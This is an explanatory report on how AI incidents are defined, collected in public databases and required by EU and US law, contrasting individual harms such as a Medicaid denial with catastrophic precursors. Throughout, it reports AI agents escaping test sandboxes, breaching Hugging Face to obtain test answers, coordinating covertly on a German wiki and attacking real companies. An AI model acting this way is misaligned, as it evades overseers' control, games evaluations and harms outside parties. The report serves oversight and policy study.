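# Individual harms and catastrophic precursors in AI incident reporting

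## Two kinds of AI incident and what a reporting scheme does

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly went wrong, with AI systems so that companies, regulators and researchers can respond and prevent a repeat. Aviation has had such schemes since the 1970s, but AI schemes are new and most countries lack one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries, found that only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while sixteen had such arrangements for identifying and monitoring risk signals.

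The events that reach such schemes differ widely. In August 2025 Marie Noon, a disabled former bank manager in Michigan, applied for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. She qualified under its rules for disabled adults who work, but the state refused her in September. According to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, the state's eligibility software, which the consulting firm Deloitte operates, had not registered her disability and so classed her income as over the limit. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for prescriptions and saw her doctor less often until the state reversed the decision in January 2026.

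Another report might come from an engineer at an AI company. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software on its own, is taking a test inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It finds a gap in the isolation, reaches the internet, looks up material that raises its score and finishes the test. The engineer sees the outgoing connection in the logs the next morning and closes the gap. Nobody has lost money, health or a benefit. This example is invented, but it resembles real events. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that the company had not approved.

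Whoever handles Noon's report needs to know how badly she suffered and who can put it right, but for the engineer's report they need to know what the agent could do next time and where else the same model is running.

### What the terms mean

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published an influential definition of an AI incident. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define it as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Noon's refusal fits if the scheme's definition of AI covers eligibility software, which its designers have to decide at the outset. The sandbox escape does not fit, because nobody was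 harmed, but it could enter the AI Incident Database, a public collection whose editors also accept "near harm" events. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find this split between harm and near harm throughout the field, including in the laws.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. A *hazard* is a condition or capability that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat the two as separate stages in a sequence. They define a hazard as a flaw in the system, which becomes a "situation" once it meets an outside environment and can then lead to either a near miss or a harm event. In the engineer's case, the gap in the sandbox was the hazard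 and the escape was the near miss. The distinction helps investigators because a near miss has a date and a sequence of steps to reconstruct, while a hazard can exist for months without anything happening.

Three more terms concern what an event means for people now and later:

- An *individual harm* is realised harm to identifiable people, whatever its severity, that does not by itself point to mass harm.
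- A *catastrophic precursor* is an event, with or without harm, which shows that a pathway to mass harm is open or has become more likely.
- An *aggregate harm* is small or moderate for each person but large in total, because one system affects very many people.

Near misses and precursors overlap only partly. If a nurse catches a wrong dose that a prescribing tool suggested, that is a near miss for one patient, but it usually provides no information about mass harm. Hospitals produce many such events. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A scheme open to all near misses will therefore receive many that are not precursors.

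Aggregate harm is the hardest of these to recognise from a single report. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, or VA OIG, reviewed a year of automated decisions on death benefits for veterans' survivors. At least 8,000 decisions or letters omitted findings in the survivor's favour, and at least 2% of decisions contained legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. A survivor with one defective letter could not have known any of this. Perset and Aranda allow for such cases by including "series of events" in their definitions, so an accumulation of smaller incidents can amount to a serious one.

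### Three separate axes

Ranking all these events on a single scale, from clerical error to catastrophe, merges three questions: how badly the event hurt the people it affected, how many people it affected, and how much we can learn from it about worse events to come. Perset and Aranda compiled dimensions of harm from more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments, and they also listed severity separately from scope, geographic scale, recurrence and whether the harm had materialised.

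| Event | Severity | People affected | Evidence of future mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan refuses Noon Medicaid | Serious | One, perhaps more | Little |
| Defective automated decisions on survivors' benefits | Mostly minor | Thousands | Little |
| Agent leaves its sandbox | None | None | Possibly strong |
| Hospital agent evades its permissions and changes one patient's dose | Serious | One | Possibly strong |

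The invented hospital case shows how one event can be both an individual harm and a precursor. A patient gets the wrong dose, which is an individual harm. The event is also a precursor because the injury happened when the agent got round a restriction that was supposed to hold. If the same model works under similar restrictions in a power company or a laboratory, they may fail there too. A form that makes the filer choose between "harm to a person" and "sign of wider risk" will leave out either the injury or the failed restriction.

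The third axis, evidence of future risk, also differs from the other two because it is an inference. Severity and numbers are facts about what happened, even if they take time to establish. Inferring future risk depends on knowing which model was involved, which safeguard failed and where else both are in use, and there is little history to check the inference against. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes real-world exposure to catastrophic risks as limited, with evidence coming mainly from capability evaluations and expert judgement, whereas cyberattacks and fraud already have a long record of incidents.

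Incidents can still be graded on this axis. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots agent incidents on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to conceal its actions). Neither scale measures harm, so an agent that breaks out of a sandbox and erases the evidence scores high on both whether or not anyone is harmed.

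### Who can see what

The people who suffer individual harms can notice them, and so can those they turn to for help. Noon had a refusal letter. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova of the advocacy group Disability Rights Michigan, gets perhaps two or three calls a month about refusals under the same programme. In 2024 a lobbyist for mental health providers had already emailed the state to warn of a related fault, which automatically placed disabled people in a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. Reporters later obtained the emails. Clinicians are well placed to notice other harms, such as delusions that have grown through a patient's months of conversation with a chatbot.

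Deployers, the organisations that offer an AI system to the public, also hear about many problems. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. The poll covered ordinary products, but there is no obvious reason AI users would go to a regulator first.

These people see the consequence but seldom the mechanism behind it. Kolosova could not get a meeting with state officials to find out why the software had failed Noon. Deloitte told KFF Health News that it had found no anomalies causing routine denials to disabled people, and the state said it knew of no systemic problem. From outside, an error affecting one applicant can look the same as a fault affecting thousands.

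Evidence of a precursor, by contrast, is usually in a developer's logs, and often nobody outside the company has any reason to complain. A developer that keeps no systematic log of misbehaviour may not know what it has missed. To study the July events, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the investigation's own account, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases.

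Outsiders do sometimes discover precursors. Two outside researchers found about 15,000 edits to a German wiki by searching the open web, according to Stan (2026) in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*. OpenAI knew of the incident and had not disclosed it. It later acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. Agents that act on the internet leave traces there, so outsiders may come to see more precursors. Developers cannot see everything either, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the deployers and computing providers who monitor agents may not see their downstream effects.

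### The path of a report

A report passes through five stages, and an event can drop out at any of them.

*Detection* occurs when a person or monitoring software identifies an incident. AI providers run automated classifiers on inputs and outputs in real time, and slower checks on stored logs. These methods miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Production incidents include more than harm to people, and a harm spread thinly over many users is probably even harder for monitors to catch.

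*Filing* requires whoever noticed the incident to know the scheme exists, be allowed to use it and be able to fill in the form. Noon could have described her letter and her bills but not the software version. A developer can supply technical detail but may prefer not to. Wei and Heim suggest that for grave events the rules could require a short early notice and let the company add its findings later.

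*Triage* is the first sorting of reports, by urgency and type. The triage officer removes spurious reports and decides who reads the rest and how soon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* proposes judging urgency (harm already occurring, speed of spread, time left to intervene) separately from potential consequences (reach, duration, reversibility). An officer who ranks reports by harm already done will always rank the sandbox escape last.

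*Analysis* can mean reconstructing one event or comparing many. In both cases the analyst looks for a *signal*, information that suggests a new or changed risk and justifies an investigation. The available material limits what an analyst can find. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing AI incident databases contain only what people have made public or submitted voluntarily.

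*Action* follows, and can mean restoring a benefit, warning other developers, ordering an audit or imposing a fine. The purposes of a scheme can conflict at this stage. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from accountability and find that few systems pursue both, because the prospect of a fine deters the people whose voluntary reports would teach the most. Noon's case calls for a remedy and someone accountable for it. The engineer's case is valuable mainly for its lessons, but the engineer's employer controls whether anyone else hears of it.

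### Four meanings of "one channel"

A *channel* is the whole reporting path: who may file, the form, the recipient, the first sorting and the analysts. People who propose "one channel" for all AI incidents may want them to share only part of this path. Most ways of sharing all or part of a channel already exist in other industries, and the examples below come from Wei and Heim's review.

With a *shared form*, everyone describes events in the same fields but may send their reports to different places. One proposal for AI is a unified reporting standard across government, industry and non-profits, without a single recipient. A *shared intake* collects reports in one place and passes each to the agency responsible. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, so the person filing doesn't need to know which agency is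 responsible.

A *shared database* holds reports that arrive through separate channels. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps one for aircraft collisions with wildlife. Most of its reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff account for 7% of the reports in the database and add detail to another 7% that also came from other sources. A *shared team of analysts* investigates reports from every channel, much as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents across several kinds of transport.

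These arrangements can be combined. MedWatch, the US system for reporting problems with medicines, is one system with many forms for different reporters. The FAA, by contrast, runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians, dispatchers and others.

A shared form, intake, database and team can also fail in different ways. A form designed around injured people may have no field for a sandbox failure, and a single intake may develop a backlog. A shared database can hold both kinds of report without anyone comparing them. A shared team needs expertise in both benefits law and model behaviour, or one kind of report will go to people who cannot judge it.

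### Measuring detection

Suppose that a triage officer reads every incoming report and flags those that might be catastrophic precursors. Four quantities describe how well this works.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true precursors that the officer flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-precursor reports that the officer flags by mistake. The *base rate* is the share of all incoming reports that are precursors. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged reports that are precursors. Analysts notice this last figure in their daily work because it measures how often a flag is worth their time.

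Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. When precursors are rare, even a careful officer's flags will mostly be false alarms, because there are so many other reports that could be wrongly flagged. Admitting thousands of benefit disputes to a channel that used to carry only developers' reports lowers the base rate, even though the precursors stay the same. Analysts who see one false alarm after another may then start to skim, which lowers sensitivity too. Sidhu and colleagues list this trade-off between sensitivity and alert fatigue among the field's unsolved problems.

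Sensitivity at triage also does not account for events that nobody filed. A screen could catch every precursor that reaches it while most remain unreported in the developer's logs. The figure that matters for safety is therefore the share of all precursors that reach an analyst. This share is hard to measure because nobody has an independent list of true precursors to compare with.

The question is whether putting individual harms and catastrophic precursors into one channel improves or degrades the detection of each. For precursors, detection improves if a larger share of the true ones reach competent analysts in time to act and false alarms stay within what those analysts can handle. It degrades if more precursors go unfiled, unflagged or unread until too late. Pooling could improve detection if reports from the public exposed behaviour that developers had missed or kept quiet. *The California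 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a related case for collecting reports of adverse events, which can reveal harms that no regulator thought to specify in advance.

The same measures apply to individual harms, where the true cases are people whom a system has wronged. Detection improves if more of their cases reach someone who can help, or if comparing their reports exposes a fault that each had taken for bad luck. It worsens if officers watching for catastrophes dismiss a refusal like Noon's as minor. Pooling reports could easily improve detection of one kind of incident while worsening detection of the other. A fair test also has to hold staff and funding constant, because a merged scheme that hires twice as many analysts may do better because of the extra analysts rather than the merger.

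## What public AI incident databases record

Several public databases already record both individual harms and catastrophic precursors. They are only part of a reporting channel, because nobody is required to file reports with them or act on what they contain. They still show which incidents a database covering both kinds collects when most of its material comes from the news.

### How the databases gather entries

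The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in November 2020 and relies on volunteers to send in links, mostly to news articles but also to court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors decide which links describe a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions up to the spring of 2026, and 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about rather than searching for them.

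The AIID held 1,460 incidents at that point and has grown quickly since. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a review by one of the database's editors, lists 148 new entries for May to July, up from 109 for the previous three months. The AIID's *AI agent system developers* page includes entries numbered as high as 1846.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it reserves the term "incident" for sudden, publicly known events, such as disruptions or emergencies, that caused or could have caused harm. The engineer's sandbox escape doesn't meet this definition until somebody discloses it. A fault in eligibility software that wrongly refuses people for years also fits poorly, because it isn't sudden. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) noted in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that AIAAIC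 and the AIID had both grown steeply but had very different totals, probably because they define and collect incidents differently.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of volunteers. A news service groups articles that seem to cover the same event, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in spring 2026. Around mid-September, the OECD showed just over 17,000 incidents and hazards combined.

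The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's entries and collects no reports itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* directs anyone with a new report to the AIID. The tracker is therefore the same size as the AIID and has the same gaps.

Automated collection covers more news but makes incidents harder to count. The OECD monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so late coverage of an old event can become a new entry. Duplicates also appear within a few days of each other, as with the OpenAI agents' edits to a German wiki, which have at least three OECD entries from the same week in September 2026. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the edits to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023. OECD's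 *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges the edits with an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and classes the wiki as critical infrastructure, although Fortune (2026) describes the site as largely dormant.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a single entry for the wiki, titled *DSEWiki* and dated 24 May 2026. An analyst who trusted the OECD dates could conclude that AI agents had been coordinating in secret for three years.

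### Four ways to classify an entry

The AIID's editors first decide whether a report describes an incident or an issue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an *incident* as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system is implicated, and an *issue* as an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. For example, researchers who show that small marks on a street sign can fool an image classifier have found an issue, because nobody has yet exploited the weakness. Editors do not have to establish the facts themselves. According to the paper, the decision usually depends on whether somebody alleges that the event meets the criteria.

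The "issue" category was introduced because reports were piling up that editors could neither accept as incidents nor comfortably reject. At least nine described facial recognition at checkpoints where Israeli security forces screen Palestinians, but none identified a person the system had mistaken for someone else. Editors could have argued that the system's existence already harmed people's privacy, which would have made it an incident. The line between issues and incidents therefore depends partly on what counts as harm.

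A *variant* is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already listed. If the checkpoint system misidentified many people, editors could record one incident and attach the rest as variants. Variants need no coverage outside the database, so ordinary people can use them to add their own cases, but only after someone else's case is listed. Another Michigan applicant could file their own refusal as a variant of Marie Noon's only if the AIID already listed hers.

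Hoffmann and Frase developed their framework at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It requires a direct link between the AI's behaviour and the harm, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour. Annotators classify the harm as tangible or intangible. *Tangible* harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, is material and can be verified by a third party. *Intangible* harm, such as psychological suffering or damage to a reputation, usually cannot be observed directly. Annotators also distinguish *harm events*, which definitely occurred, from *harm issues*, which did not occur but had a reasonable probability of doing so. A near miss is a harm issue in which the harm was imminent.

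One entry can include several harms. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Dutch welfare fraud detection system that wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. Many fell into debt, which is a tangible harm. The system also accused immigrant families disproportionately, which the framework classes as bias. The 2023 framework distinguished types of harm but did not yet measure their severity or spread, so it would class a small debt and a ruinous one the same way.

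The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy describes the causes of incidents instead of their harms. An annotator records what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical failure produced the incident. The annotator labels each answer "known" or "potential" and includes the supporting passage and their reasoning. This suits press reports, which rarely explain the technology in full. GMF works less well when people cause harm with a system that functions as designed, as with deepfakes.

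Annotating incidents by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that, of the more than 750 incidents in the AIID, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in categories based on CSET's. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described the original method, which used ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, civil rights and privacy. A language model first summarises the reports and lists the harms they mention. It then rates each harm in a separate step, using only structured information about the harms, because the surrounding commentary had caused misclassifications. If an AI system escapes and no victim is reported, the second step therefore has no harm to rate.

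The ratings are also uncertain. In spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of severity scores differed from a human's by one or two points. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' final joint ratings at least that closely, but that level of agreement is low and ten incidents is a very small sample.

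### One entry under each scheme

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, models got past the intended limits of their sandbox, reached Hugging Face's live systems and obtained solutions to the test. The table compares this entry with two cases from the previous section, the invented sandbox escape and Noon's refusal. The AIID and OECD labels for Hugging Face come from those databases, and the others come from applying each scheme's definitions.

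| Scheme | Hugging Face attack | Harmless sandbox escape | Noon's refusal, if the software counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | Incident if editors see a near harm, otherwise issue | Incident |
| OECD monitor | Incident: economic or property harm, reputational harm | Hazard | Incident |
| CSET | Harm event: intangible, and tangible if the clean-up cost money | Near miss or other harm issue | Harm event: tangible (financial loss) |
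| GMF | Potential failure: agents went beyond the permitted network | The same potential failure | Potential failure: software did not register a disability |
| MIT severity | Above negligible for property, money or privacy at most | Negligible in every category | Above negligible for money, perhaps for rights |

The schemes that classify harm treat the Hugging Face attack much like any other breach of a company. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) lists "business" as the affected group, and the monitor's software labelled the event an incident on the grounds that harm had occurred. Only GMF groups the attack with the harmless escape, because it classifies incidents by what failed rather than by who was harmed. An analyst looking for precursors would need that grouping, but GMF covered only about a quarter of the AIID's entries by 2024.

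### What the 2026 reviews found

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed definitions, taxonomies, monitoring and reporting, and found inconsistencies in all of them. They consider inconsistent definitions a bigger problem than competing taxonomies, because definitions determine what people have to report, while one database can use several taxonomies to answer different questions. The databases treat near harm differently, so their counts of "AI incidents" measure different things. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems.

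In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework of 29 criteria to standardise incident reports. The criteria cover how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, whether several systems interacted, and whether the AI caused the harm directly or contributed to it. A filer can also indicate overreliance, deliberate misuse or human error, and specify affected groups such as children or trade unions. Several of these details would help an analyst studying an escaped agent. But the framework keeps the OECD's definition of an incident, so an escape that harmed nobody would not qualify for a report.

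Raw totals from incident databases can be misleading. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had only 12 matching entries for 2025, but the language model that assessed them estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two broad entries, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

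Even a clean count combines three things: how often people report incidents, how much they use AI and how often that use causes harm. Mengesha and colleagues propose separating them in three steps:

1. The analyst writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period.
2. The analyst estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources, then experts' ranges. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to give an estimate.
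3. The analyst divides harm by exposure and compares the trends. If exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, the problem is *escalating*. If exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, it is *mitigating*. The reverse is *concentrating*, and if both are falling the problem is *receding*. Trends too uncertain to call are *unclassifiable*.

For chatbots and self-harm, they estimated that US conversations in which users sought support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds, but their share fell from about 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave the label "mitigating" a 59% probability, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. These estimates depend heavily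 on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which they applied to every other chatbot.

The method is an improvement for harms that happen often but offers less for precursors. For sandbox escapes, exposure would be something like the number of test runs, which developers know but rarely publish. Without that number, the right label is "unclassifiable". A trend also takes at least two periods to establish, but a single escape may already justify an investigation. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their framework will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

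### Which individual harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues explain that an event must pass six filters before it appears in a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, keep a record and disclose it. The report must then reach the database and be judged within its scope. If half of the remaining events passed each filter, one in 64 would appear in the database.

Public AI incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people with the time and money to complain. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

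Noon's case was more likely than most to be recorded, because she had a lawyer and a news organisation investigated. The callers who contact her lawyer every month about similar refusals are less likely to leave a public record, since a refusal letter reaches only one person. Of the 148 entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, eight concern public institutions, civil rights and automated decisions, and only one of those involves access to social benefits, in South Africa. Another 27 concern scams and impersonation. Fake videos are public by nature, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that systems for generating video, voice or images account for around half of reported incidents across the whole AIID.

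Well-known companies also appear often. Nine of the 11 entries on chatbots and personal harm in Atherton's list name ChatGPT or one of its models. ChatGPT has the most users, so part of this imbalance reflects use rather than press attention.

Editors' interests affect the totals too. Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. But the Kosovo search shows that one editor can recover harms the international press ignored.

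### Which precursors got in

The AIID recorded many of the precursors that became public in 2026, and it added the Hugging Face attack soon after the facts came out. An editor created the entry on 22 July, according to its Japanese version, *インシデント 1604* (2026). That was 11 days after the attack, six days after Hugging Face disclosed it and one day after OpenAI said its models were responsible.

Other entries took longer to appear. Incident 1613, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites, is dated 7 April but did not enter the AI Incident Database until late July. Incident 1668 covers the German wiki, which reached the news more than three months after the incident date.

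Three more entries describe Claude models that attacked real companies during security tests. All three are dated 30 July, which is probably when the public learned of the attacks, not when they happened. Analysts therefore cannot safely use AIID dates to measure how long developers took to detect or disclose a precursor.

The AIID filed all of these as incidents rather than issues, and none is labelled as a precursor. Atherton's list puts Incidents 1604 and 1613 in a group of 11 entries on agents, cybersecurity and misuse, alongside phishing sites and ransomware. Those two incidents are the only ones among the 148 entries (about 1.4%) in which a model acted outside the limits of a test.

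The most informative details are in the free text. In Incident 1627, Claude Opus 4.7 continued attacking after recognising that its target was probably a real company, whereas in Incident 1629 another Claude model stopped when it realised the same thing. This difference matters a great deal for judging what the models might do next, but a severity score would reflect only the damage to each company.

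### The case for open entry

The best argument for broad databases is that nobody can list every kind of harm in advance. When the AIID opened in 2020, hardly anyone was using chatbots for emotional support, and AI agents were not breaking into companies' computer systems. Its short definition covered both once they began to happen, while a list of reportable harms drawn up that year would probably have omitted them.

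Broad inclusion criteria can also reveal aggregate harms. Paeth and colleagues report that the AIID accepts these harms even though they are hard to compare with other cases. Because the database keeps the original reports, researchers can apply new categories to old entries, which Mylius gives as a main reason to automate classification. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on the technology of the mid-2010s would now put most incidents under "other", but an archive of full reports can remain useful after such a change.

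The argument for a broad definition is strongest for individual harms, where the main obstacle is often that nobody has connected scattered cases. For precursors, a broad definition helps only after a developer, a victim or an outside researcher has made the event public. Incident 1803, in which an OpenAI research agent compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers, is based on a single report, and the AIID would have no entry for it if nobody had published that report.

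## What the laws require to be reported

A law, unlike a public database, can oblige the company that holds the logs to report an event. How much such a law adds to a public database depends on its trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. The European Union's trigger is mainly harm, and a single death is enough. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These states mostly require a report only after an injury. Two bills in the US Congress would extend reporting to more events that hurt nobody.

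| Rule | Trigger | Harm needed? | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident, high-risk system | Yes | Provider | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Confidential |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Code of Practice | Serious incident, most capable general-purpose models | Yes, except for security breaches | Provider | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type | Confidential |
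| California SB 53 (in force) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | For three of the four | Developer; public may | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yearly anonymised summary |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same four | Same | Developer; public may | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same four | Same | Developer; public may | Emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Yearly summary from 2029 |
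| California SB 243 (in force) | Chatbot referrals to crisis services | No | Chatbot operator | Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | Published data |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | For one of the four | Developer; public may | Commerce Department | 72 hours | Yearly summary to Congress |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Behaviour, weights, capabilities, near misses | No | Developers that Commerce designates | Commerce Department | 7 days | Confidential |

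### One definition and two recipients in the EU

The EU AI Act uses the same term, *serious incident*, for a faulty benefits system and for the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
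- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition has no minimum number of victims. The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person acted on the system's output, such as when a doctor relied on a wrong reading of a scan. The definition excludes events that harmed nobody, even alarming ones.

Article 73 applies the definition to *high-risk* systems, which include software for deciding on public benefits, hiring and credit. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The report is due once the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted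 infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. Where another EU law imposes an equivalent duty, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, so companies don't have to report the same injury twice.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU market. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show compliance, turns this phrase into deadlines. They run from the moment when a company learns that its model was involved:

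- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves, so whoever has them can run the model. The five-day tier is the most useful for detecting precursors because it covers stolen weights even if no one has yet used them to do harm. Its deadline is also shorter than the one for a death, which makes sense if deadlines reflect how much time remains to intervene rather than how bad the outcome already is. Under the Code, a company includes data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident it is already reporting, so it doesn't report isolated near misses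 to the AI Office this way.

The Commission has a separate template for each reporting duty. It published draft guidance on Article 73, with a template, in September 2025, and issued the template for general-purpose models that November. If a general-purpose model inside a high-risk system contributes to a death, two companies may each send a different form to a different recipient, and neither recipient sees the whole event unless the recipients exchange reports.

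The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so postponing those rules would also delay its practical effect. The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025.

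### California's four triggers

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes the exceptions, such as harm from information that was already public in a similar form.

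The words "single incident" exclude most aggregate harms. A chatbot that injured one person a week in different cities might eventually injure more than 50 people, but each injury would be a separate incident.

Developers must report any *critical safety incident*. A California State Assembly analysis lists the four kinds:

- **Stolen weights:** unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
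- **Mass harm:** harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm occurs. The triggers for stolen weights and loss of control require an injury, but one injured person is enough, so they cover precursors that are also individual harms. In the invented hospital example, an agent evaded its permissions and changed a patient's dose. If the patient fell ill and the evasion counted as loss of control, the developer would have to report it. If a nurse caught the dose in time, the developer would have to report the same failure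 only if it met all the conditions for deception.

The mass-harm trigger is ambiguous. It refers to "harm" from a risk that materialised, but doesn't repeat the thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The natural reading is that one of those thresholds must be met, but a lawyer could argue that an attack of the feared kind counts even if it killed three people.

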